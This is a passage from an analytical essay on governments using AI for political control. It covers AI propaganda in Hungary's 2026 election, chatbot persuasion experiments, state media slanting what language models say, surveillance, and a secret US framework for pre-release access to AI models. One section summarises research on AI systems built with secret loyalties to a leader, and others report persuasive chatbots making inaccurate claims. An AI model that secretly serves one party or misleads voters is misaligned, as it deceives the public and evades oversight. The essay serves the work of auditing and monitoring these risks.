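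Google and Meta had stopped carrying political advertising in the EU by October 2025, which deprived Fidesz of a tool it had used to dominate social media. But Lakmusz found that 14 Fidesz candidates still ran 181 advertisements on Facebook in the first 25 days of January, only 19 of which Facebook later classified as political and removed. According to Political Capital, the party also tried to make up for weak engagement by flooding social media with content. Its politicians posted twice as much as they had before and twice as much as their rivals could, but TISZA's candidates reached two to three times as many people.

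A few weeks before the vote, 73% of Hungarians surveyed said they had seen such AI videos on social media. But several signs suggest that the videos did not win people over. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* reports that 62% rejected the claim that Ukraine and Western actors wanted to draw Hungary into the war. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts attracted 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. An expert interviewed in Global Voices' *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026) thinks Fidesz started using AI too early and too cheaply. One image, which hardly anyone could mistake for a photograph, showed a German politician leading Magyar on a leash. Most people who commented on such material objected to it, even on the pages of pro-government media. Magyar also reused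 the government's AI propaganda in his own content, according to *Breaking the Spell*, a report by the pro-democracy group D-Hub.

This is good evidence that the videos did not prevent Fidesz's defeat, but weaker evidence that they changed nobody's mind. People who comment on Facebook are not a random sample of voters, and the number of interactions partly measures how enthusiastic a politician's existing supporters are. Fear of war fell before the election, but might have fallen further without the videos. A policy paper by Political Capital (2026) argues instead that Fidesz's remaining support, over a third of the vote, suggests its campaign had a significant impact. That doesn't follow, because Fidesz won 54% in 2022 without a comparable wave of AI videos, and many of its voters had other reasons to stay. A sound estimate of the videos' effect would require showing them to randomly chosen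 voters and comparing their opinions with those of voters who had not seen them.

### Chatbots that persuade one voter at a time

Researchers have run experiments of this kind with chatbots. A chatbot uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Unlike a video, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections.

In an experiment about two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after, and moved an average of 2 to 3 points toward the candidate the chatbot supported (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Likely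 Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward Harris (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

The effects were larger in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Scientific American reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Supporters of the other side moved by up to 10 points, and about one in ten changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

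A 3-point shift on such a scale does not mean that 3% of people changed their vote. A Trump supporter whose rating moves from 10 to 20 in Harris's direction will still vote for Trump. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the targets of a covert campaign would not.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes chatbots persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants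 still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Lin and colleagues also found that about a third of the effect they measured lasted a month.

Models were most persuasive when instructed to give people facts and evidence. Those that made more checkable claims changed more minds, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than 1 point. An incumbent with detailed files on voters may therefore gain more from using them to decide whom to contact than to decide what to say.

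Fact-checking found 81% of the claims accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive setups, which moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Yet when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it did not become more persuasive. The errors seem to come from making many claims quickly, and a campaign that corrected them might be almost as persuasive. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stick to facts.

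Newer trials compare AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours on issues they had chosen. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Part of its advantage was speed, since the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters.

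*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which AI asked people to sign a real petition. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The setups that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and facts were the least effective of eight approaches to getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In this respect the AI resembled brokers who bring out an incumbent's existing supporters, though signing a petition online takes less effort than voting.

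All of these participants were paid, so the experiments do not show how many voters would talk politics with a chatbot for nine minutes in their own time. Suppose a country has 5 million voters, one in ten people who have such a conversation switches to the incumbent, and a third of those switches last until election day. The incumbent would need 1.5 million conversations to gain 50,000 votes, or 1% of the total. That would be difficult with an openly partisan chatbot, but easier if the government could build a chatbot into a service people already use.

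Chatbots may also be less persuasive when people know their purpose. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. An incumbent that used a chatbot would therefore have a motive to hide its own role. However, Lin and colleagues' participants changed their views even though they knew what the chatbot was for.

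Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters. These reports do not establish that an incumbent has changed an election this way, and it would be hard to find out. Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot's conversation is different for each person, and often only that person and the operator have a copy. The operator also does not need a large AI company, which might keep records or refuse the work. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies, which made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A party could run a model of that size on its own computers.

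### State influence on chatbots' answers

A government may also affect what voters learn from chatbots it does not run. Developers train language models on text from the internet, and where a government controls the press, much of the news in that country's language comes from outlets that favour it. A model trained on this text may repeat its slant.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, followed this process in six studies, most of them about China. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found 3.1 million documents that closely matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and as much as 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Companies do not disclose what they train commercial models on, so the researchers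 looked for traces of the same material in the models' output. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models completed 3% to 10% of them correctly, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases from the web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese to questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This is the project's strongest evidence of cause and effect, because the two versions differed only in the added training. It doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models, which learn from far more text and then receive further training from their developers.

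The researchers asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine people who did not know which language each answer had come from judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. In a similar audit of 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English for countries with less media freedom, but the language made little difference for those with a free press.

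Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the 37-country result is a correlation. People in some countries may write more warmly about their government for reasons other than press control, and English-language writing about unfree countries may be especially critical. The researchers studied China in detail to find out whether training data could explain the pattern, but they did not repeat the training experiment for the other countries.

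The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the main studies with current models and found much the same. Across 38 countries, answers tended to be more pro-government where press freedom was lower (a correlation of −0.89). Every current model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable to China in both languages, which shows that comparing languages can miss a bias that a model has in all of them.

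Some governments, or their supporters, try to influence models on purpose. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the network almost certainly aims to shape chatbots' answers, and reports finding its content in Common Crawl, a popular archive of web pages. Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that state efforts to control the media can also influence models unintentionally. A government that buys up newspapers to win the next election may therefore make chatbots' answers more favorable to it.

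No study has measured how many votes this changes. A slightly more favorable answer about a president is much less persuasive than a conversation designed to persuade, although it may reach far more people. People may also resist it less, because a chatbot can repeat a state channel's message without naming its source, whereas someone who watches the channel usually knows who runs it. Tech Policy Press' *Language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda* describes this problem.

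### Surveillance and software that picks out individuals

The best-known research on AI and political control comes from China, whose national leaders do not face competitive elections. It is therefore about how a government prevents unrest, though an incumbent elsewhere could use the same tools against people who organise rallies or campaign for the opposition.

Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that autocrats who cannot identify their opponents have to keep the whole population content, for example by spending on public services. Surveillance identifies the opponents, so the ruler can repress them individually and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties as the police introduced a digital surveillance system called the Golden Shield. In counties that received the system, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists,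 while provision of public goods fell. The system predates modern AI, but the argument applies even more to software that can search faces automatically.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined facial recognition using records of Chinese police purchases. Local unrest led to more purchases. To test whether the technology then reduced unrest, the study used the weather, because people are more likely to protest on fine days. Good weather produced less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition. Those places may also have improved their policing in other ways, so the cameras may not account for all of the reduction. A follow-up by the same team, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest at home.

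In March 2025, a year before the 2026 election, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and gave police a similar power, allowing them to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. A very large crowd still marched in Budapest that June. The law shows that police could use facial recognition at a political gathering, but it is not evidence that the government used it against TISZA's supporters.

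Software can also help officials choose which names to remove from an electoral roll. Interstate Crosscheck, an American programme run by the state of Kansas, compared the rolls of participating states and flagged registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth as possible duplicates. The states then decided what to do about them. The matching was much simpler than modern AI, but it shows how an apparently neutral rule can go wrong. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimated that one proposed way of using the matches would obstruct about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

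Such errors arise because different people often share a name and birth date. Suppose that two states each have 500 registered voters called Maria Garcia, whose birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. That makes 500 × 500 = 250,000 possible pairs across the two states, each with a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing a birth date. The program would flag about 11 pairs even if nobody had registered twice. Groups in which many people share a few surnames would lose more eligible voters than others, although the rule does not refer to them. As with a roll left out of date, outsiders could not tell whether an official had chosen a loose rule on purpose. The Crosscheck estimate is evidence that the method was bad, but it is not evidence that anyone planned to help the party in power.

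### How uses of AI fare on the four tests

The table applies the four tests of observability to each use.

| Use of AI | Can an outsider witness it? | Can they attribute it to the incumbent? | Does it break a clear rule? | Is there a baseline for its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public videos | Yes | Easily on official accounts, rarely on anonymous ones | Seldom, especially if labelled | Only if researchers run an experiment |
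| Private chatbot persuasion | Usually only the voter and the operator can | Hard without the operator's records | Depends on rules about data and disclosure | Yes in experiments, not in a real campaign |
| State influence on chatbots' answers | Anyone can test the answers, but not most training data | Hard, because the text passes through a developer | Usually not | Other languages for the answers, none for votes |
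| Facial recognition | Purchases may be public, searches seldom are | Usually, if the police bought it | Depends on national law | Weak, because nobody counts people who stay at home |
| Removals from the electoral roll | Yes, if officials publish the old and new rolls | The officials are known, their motives are not | Yes, if eligible voters lose their registration unlawfully | Yes, by checking who was eligible |

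Observers in Hungary could document the public videos but had no measure of their effect. Researchers have measured the effect of private chatbots precisely, but an observer may not know that a campaign is using one.

Observers could pose as voters to look for a persuasive chatbot. If the chatbot broke a rule in one conversation out of 50, 100 test conversations would have an 87% chance of catching it at least once. If it broke a rule in one out of 1,000, the chance would fall to about 10%. These figures assume that the chatbot contacts the observers and treats them like everyone else. A campaign that approaches only pensioners in certain villages would probably never contact the observers, so they would also have to ask real voters to share their conversations.

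Chatbots that anyone can use are easier to check. An observation mission could ask several of them the same questions about the parties throughout the campaign, in every language spoken in the country. It would still have to decide what an unbiased answer looks like. The American think tank FDD (2026) avoided this problem by studying which state-aligned media outlets chatbots cite, because citations are easier to measure than bias. But a chatbot can repeat claims from state media in its training data without citing anything.

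Removals from the voter roll are the easiest of the less visible uses of AI to investigate, because each one concerns a particular person. Observers who obtained the list of removed names could trace a random sample of 400 without seeing the software. If 20% of the sample turned out to be eligible voters, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But to show that officials had designed the matching rule to hurt the opposition, observers would need the rule and a record of why the officials chose it.

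## Whether AI-enabled control would move toward what is hardest to measure

Incumbents can use AI in ways that anyone can see, such as a campaign video, or in ways that leave outsiders almost nothing to examine. Their choice probably depends partly on what happens to a government when its manipulation is exposed.

Control is likely to move toward less observable forms when three conditions hold. First, a monitor's findings must carry a penalty, such as lost aid, a lawsuit or an angry electorate. Second, a less observable method must be able to do the same job. Third, the government must need a certain level of control, so that if it gives up some control by one method, it has to replace it by another, as in the cost model used earlier.

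A government has no reason to hide its control if open control carries no penalty, and open control also warns people. China's government, for example, publishes rules that require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". If there is a penalty but no hidden method would work, a government has to accept the penalty or do without the control. If it doesn't need a fixed amount of control, monitoring may reduce the total amount it uses.

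As with election manipulation, growth in hidden control would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because governments may add hidden control as AI gets cheaper without giving up visible control. Nobody has data that could show whether AI leads governments to replace visible control or add to it, but monitors have tracked for decades how governments treat prisoners and opponents.

### Torture that leaves no marks

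In *Civic power and violence*, the political scientist Darius Rejali (2004) argued that torture that leaves few marks is more typical of democracies, because the public there monitors officials. Dictators generally have no interest in hiding the wounds, which help to intimidate everyone else. This matches the prediction that governments conceal violence only where exposure would harm them.

In *Torture and Democracy*, Rejali traces torture techniques that leave no marks to low-level police and soldiers in the United States, Britain and France, who learned that visible scars could cause a scandal. They turned to electricity, ice, water, noise, drugs and stress positions, and these methods spread to other countries along with democracy and human rights after the Second World War. Rejali said in Harper's *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (2008) that a prisoner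 without marks is not believed. Gilmore, in *Review of Darius Rejali's Torture and Democracy*, thinks later human rights reports confirm Rejali's hypothesis.

The history is good evidence that some torturers adapted to scrutiny, but weaker evidence of how often they did. Torture that leaves no scars to prove it years later may go unrecorded, so it could have been more common before monitoring than the archives suggest. The later reports come from organisations that had learned to look for these techniques, and observers' reports of early election manipulation have the same problem. Police also copy methods from each other through training and joint operations, which could have spread the techniques without any pressure from monitors.

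Research on courts suggests that monitoring can both deter abuse and shift it to forms that are harder to detect. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* reports that countries with effective courts are less likely to commit repressive violations, but that such courts also encourage officials to hide torture instead of ending it. Voters may punish torture less than judges do, because police often torture people whom voters fear. A government might therefore hide from its courts a method of control that it would happily show to its supporters.

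### Treaties and forced disappearance

A forced disappearance is harder to document than a shooting by soldiers, which leaves a body. State agents take someone away and the state conceals what happened, so outsiders have no body to examine and often no proof that the person was ever in custody.

Payne and Abouharb compared ordinary extrajudicial killings with disappearances in *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2015). The treaty in the title protects rights such as liberty and security, and the United Nations monitors the governments that have joined it. According to The Conversation's *Forced disappearances are on the rise*, Payne and Abouharb found that these governments were more likely than those outside the treaty to switch from ordinary extrajudicial killings to disappearances. This is closer to a test of displacement than Rejali's history, because it follows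 two methods that can replace each other and compares governments that accepted monitoring with those that did not.

The same article reports that the number of countries with at least 50 disappearances rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015, and that a UN working group had 45,120 active cases from 91 states by September 2017. Disappearances are therefore common, but the figures are little help in judging the treaty, since a country that joined decades ago may have begun using disappearances because of a new war.

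Governments also choose whether to join the treaty, and one that already expected scrutiny might both sign it and start hiding its killings. In that case, the treaty would not be the cause. Families in member countries may have better ways to report a missing relative, so recorded disappearances could rise even if no more take place. Governments may also have a reason besides deniability to make people disappear, because relatives who do not know whether someone is alive may be afraid to speak out.

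The penalty for breaking the treaty is also modest, since UN experts can criticise a government but cannot fine it or remove it from office. If the switch is real, governments respond even to mild scrutiny, which would make the prediction about AI more worrying. If it isn't, the governments that joined the treaty most likely differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture. Together, the torture and disappearance studies make the prediction plausible, but neither used random assignment, unlike the Ghanaian election experiments.

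### Forms of state control over AI

A government can use AI to control people, or it can control the AI that people use. The table covers both.

| Form of control | What outsiders can usually examine | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Public surveillance systems | Cameras, tenders, budgets | Whom the police search for |
| Automated scoring of citizens | Decisions that people receive | The data and weights behind a score |
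| Altered chatbot answers | Replies to test questions | Replies to selected users, and who ordered the change |
| Informal pressure on developers | A change in a product, or a leak | The conversation that led to it |
| Hidden loyalties in a model | Possibly nothing until the model acts on them | Whom the model serves, and when |

Cameras only partly fit the prediction. To discourage people from attending a rally, a government needs them to know about the cameras, so it cannot keep the system hidden. If it only wants to identify the organisers, it can work in secret, for instance by buying location data from a phone company instead of putting up cameras.

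In automated scoring, a program gives each person a number that officials use to allocate benefits or choose whom to inspect. It could do some of what mayors did with workfare in rural Hungary. If the program ranks applicants partly by district, applicants from opposition districts can end up at the bottom of the list without anybody making a threat. But people know when they lose a benefit, so a large bias would show up in the pattern of decisions even if the formula stayed secret.

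Informal pressure on a developer can be harder to detect than a law about what chatbots may say, because it doesn't have to be written down. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the Trump administration's approach to AI companies as a "shadow AI policy", made through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Such pressure doesn't have to concern politics, and a government may have good reasons for it, but an outsider who sees only the changed product cannot tell what the government asked for.

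*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes AI systems built to be openly loyal to an institution's leader from systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve everyone but advance one person's interests. Secret loyalties are the least observable form of AI-enabled control. The distinction closely fits the prediction, because a head of state whom nobody can punish could order the army to use loyal AI, while a person without that authority would have to hide the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the head of an AI company could use the company's best systems to build in loyalties that other people cannot detect.

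They write about the seizure of power, but add that exclusive access to advanced AI could also help a leader who is eroding democracy gradually, by improving propaganda and finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. They describe this as a risk and give no example of a government or company that has done it. An incumbent facing an ordinary election might also find an AI system with a hidden loyalty unnecessarily dangerous, since a scandal over it could lose more votes than biased news had gained.

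### The US framework for access before release

The United States has a current example of terms that outsiders cannot inspect. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose ability to attack or defend computers passes a set threshold. The order classifies the testing process and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. It also directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

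Officially, this is cooperation on computer security. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Critics describe the same programme as licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the developer Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat a request as optional, though it concedes that the action may have been legitimate.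 The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the programme involuntary licensing in practice. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that the order created a useful framework but should have made it mandatory.

The White House finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who argued that the administration did not have to share information widely just because it was unclassified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners were or whether they included foreign governments.

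*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and that the government cited an exemption for classified information as one of its legal grounds for withholding it. That seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, although parts of a document can be classified when the rest is not.

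The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, without anyone outside knowing. There is no evidence that it did so, but an observer could not rule it out without the list of partners, which is not public.

The secrecy does not confirm the prediction either. According to a legal analysis on Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and courts would have stopped it. On a suspicious reading, the courts play the role of the monitor, and the government replaced a formal rule with private requests because they are harder to observe. But a government worried about hackers would also keep the threshold secret, partly because developers who knew it could train a model to score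 just below it. The government's behaviour would look much the same in either case, and the documents that might show which reading is right are among the 60 pages.

### How many questions it takes to find an altered answer

Outsiders can still test the product when terms are secret. Suppose a developer alters 1% of a chatbot's answers about politics, at random. Each answer then has a 99% chance of being normal, and the chance that n answers are all normal is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. So 299 random questions, which a student could ask in a few days, give a 95% chance of getting at least one altered answer.

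If the developer targets only 1% of users and alters only 1% of their answers, the rate falls to one answer in 10,000. The tester then needs about 30,000 questions, each from a different account. Using fewer accounts takes more questions. At 100 per account, the tester needs about 470 accounts and 47,000 questions. With fewer than 299 accounts, no number of questions is enough, because the chance that none of the accounts belongs to the targeted group stays above 5%.

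The test accounts also have to resemble real users. If the developer targets only people who have used the service for years, a tester who asks 30,000 questions from new accounts will find nothing and may wrongly report that the chatbot is free of manipulation.

The tester also has to recognise an altered answer. About three of the 30,000 answers would be altered, but a checking method that wrongly flags one normal answer in 200 would also produce about 150 false alarms. Asking a flagged question again doesn't show whether the first answer was altered. The developer alters only 1% of a targeted user's answers, so the second answer will probably be normal either way. Black-box testing, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs, is therefore good at finding broad bias but poor at finding narrow bias.

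### Reasons to expect control to stay visible

Software can leave more evidence than older forms of pressure. A mayor who threatens a villager in conversation creates no document, but a chatbot that treats some users differently needs a stored list of those users or a rule for picking them out. Operators can delete these records, but they may not delete every copy before the government loses office. The governments of Hungary and Serbia both lost office in 2026. Officials who expect a successor to read the records have a reason not to create them.

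AI also makes monitoring cheaper. A program can quickly send 30,000 questions and compare the replies, for €300 if each question costs one cent. Cheaper monitoring will probably raise the risk of some forms of control more than others, because a program can read public answers far more easily than it can pass for a long-standing user. That would give governments a reason to switch to the forms that are harder to monitor.

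Insiders are another source of evidence, and an operation with fewer of them is less likely to be exposed. Suppose each person who knows about an operation has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. An operation that involves 500 people then has a more than 99% chance of exposure within a year, while one that involves five has a chance of about 5%. Stuffing ballot boxes across a country takes hundreds of people or more, but changing a model's instructions may take only a handful. Davidson and colleagues worry in part that AI could let a small group do what once required the cooperation of many.

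Finally, most governments depend on suppliers for computing power, models and cameras. This leaves records such as contracts and invoices, and suppliers sometimes talk about their dealings with governments. The American case is encouraging because outsiders have learned a good deal about the government's framework without seeing the document. OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request. People briefed on the framework described some of its terms to reporters on the day of the White House meetings, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" but did not clearly define that phrase. The lawsuit forced the government to disclose the framework's title, date and length.

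These objections are strongest for large systems such as camera networks and national scoring schemes, which need many staff and several suppliers. They are much weaker for a small change that a few people make to a model already in use. A government that can persuade one developer to cooperate avoids most of the suppliers, staff and paperwork that would otherwise reveal what it was doing.

### Measures that are harder to evade

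Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. The share of polling stations with orderly voting is informative as long as governments do not plan their manipulation around it. When a good score brings aid or approval, a government can make the voting orderly and manipulate other parts of the election. A fixed list of indicators of AI-enabled control would give governments the same incentive to manipulate what the list leaves out.

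Random audits make it harder for a government to move manipulation to systems that won't be inspected. Suppose a government runs 100 AI systems and has rigged five of them, and auditors have time to inspect ten. If they inspect the same ten every year, the government can avoid detection by keeping those ten clean. If they choose ten at random, they have about a 42% chance of including at least one rigged system. The selection has to stay secret until the inspection begins, since party agents in Ghana apparently moved false registrations away from places with observers. Random audits also deter manipulation only if someone acts on the findings.

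Testers can also change their questions, because a developer who knows them can correct a chatbot's answers to those questions and leave its other answers unchanged. Using new questions every month prevents this but makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot has become more biased or the test has become harder. As a compromise, testers could keep the same secret core of questions for comparison over time and replace the others. Test questions can stay secret even if the rules are public. For example, the American government could publish who may become a trusted partner, and on what terms, without revealing how it measures a model's ability to break into computers.

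Researchers can measure outcomes without guessing which method a government used. They can ask a random sample of citizens whether they know what the opposition proposes, or check whether people in opposition districts wait longer for benefits, rather than look for altered answers. If a method works, its effect has to appear somewhere, even if the government hides the method itself. Outcome measures are best for deciding where to look, because it is hard to attribute an outcome to manipulation. Voters may know little about the opposition because it campaigned badly, and the dispute over whether incumbents win more often than they used to shows how many explanations can fit one result.

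Auditors need logs and contracts to find out who caused a bias. With the logs, they could compare the answers that different groups of users received without asking 30,000 disguised questions. Contracts can show whether a ministry paid for a change. But logs contain private conversations, and an auditor's copy could be used for surveillance, so auditors should see samples with names removed, preferably on the operator's own machines. To address hidden loyalties, Davidson and colleagues recommend that the AI systems themselves be audited and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers. If one provider's model has a hidden loyalty, the others' models are less likely to share it.

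In September 2026, six American AI companies signed a White House accord that included independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have until 31 December to hire external auditors (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and contains no penalties (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026). Auditors hired to check a company's safety controls might also never see what a government has asked that company to do, unless their contract covers it.

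Any such monitoring scheme fails if a government can refuse access without penalty. If monitors score five areas from 0 to 10, and a government deserves 8 in three of them and 2 in the other two, its average with full access is 5.6. If it refuses access to the two bad areas and the monitors leave them out, its average rises to 8. If the monitors score each refusal as zero, its average falls to 4.8, so the government does better by letting them in.

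A zero for refusing to share documents is too harsh when a government has a real secret to protect. If honest governments often refuse, a refusal is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing, as with a failure to invite election observers. Monitors could instead list each refusal as a separate finding, with the government's reason and any alternative it offered, such as letting a security-cleared reviewer or a judge read the documents in private. A government with a real security concern can usually accept one of these alternatives, so rejecting them all is stronger grounds for suspicion.
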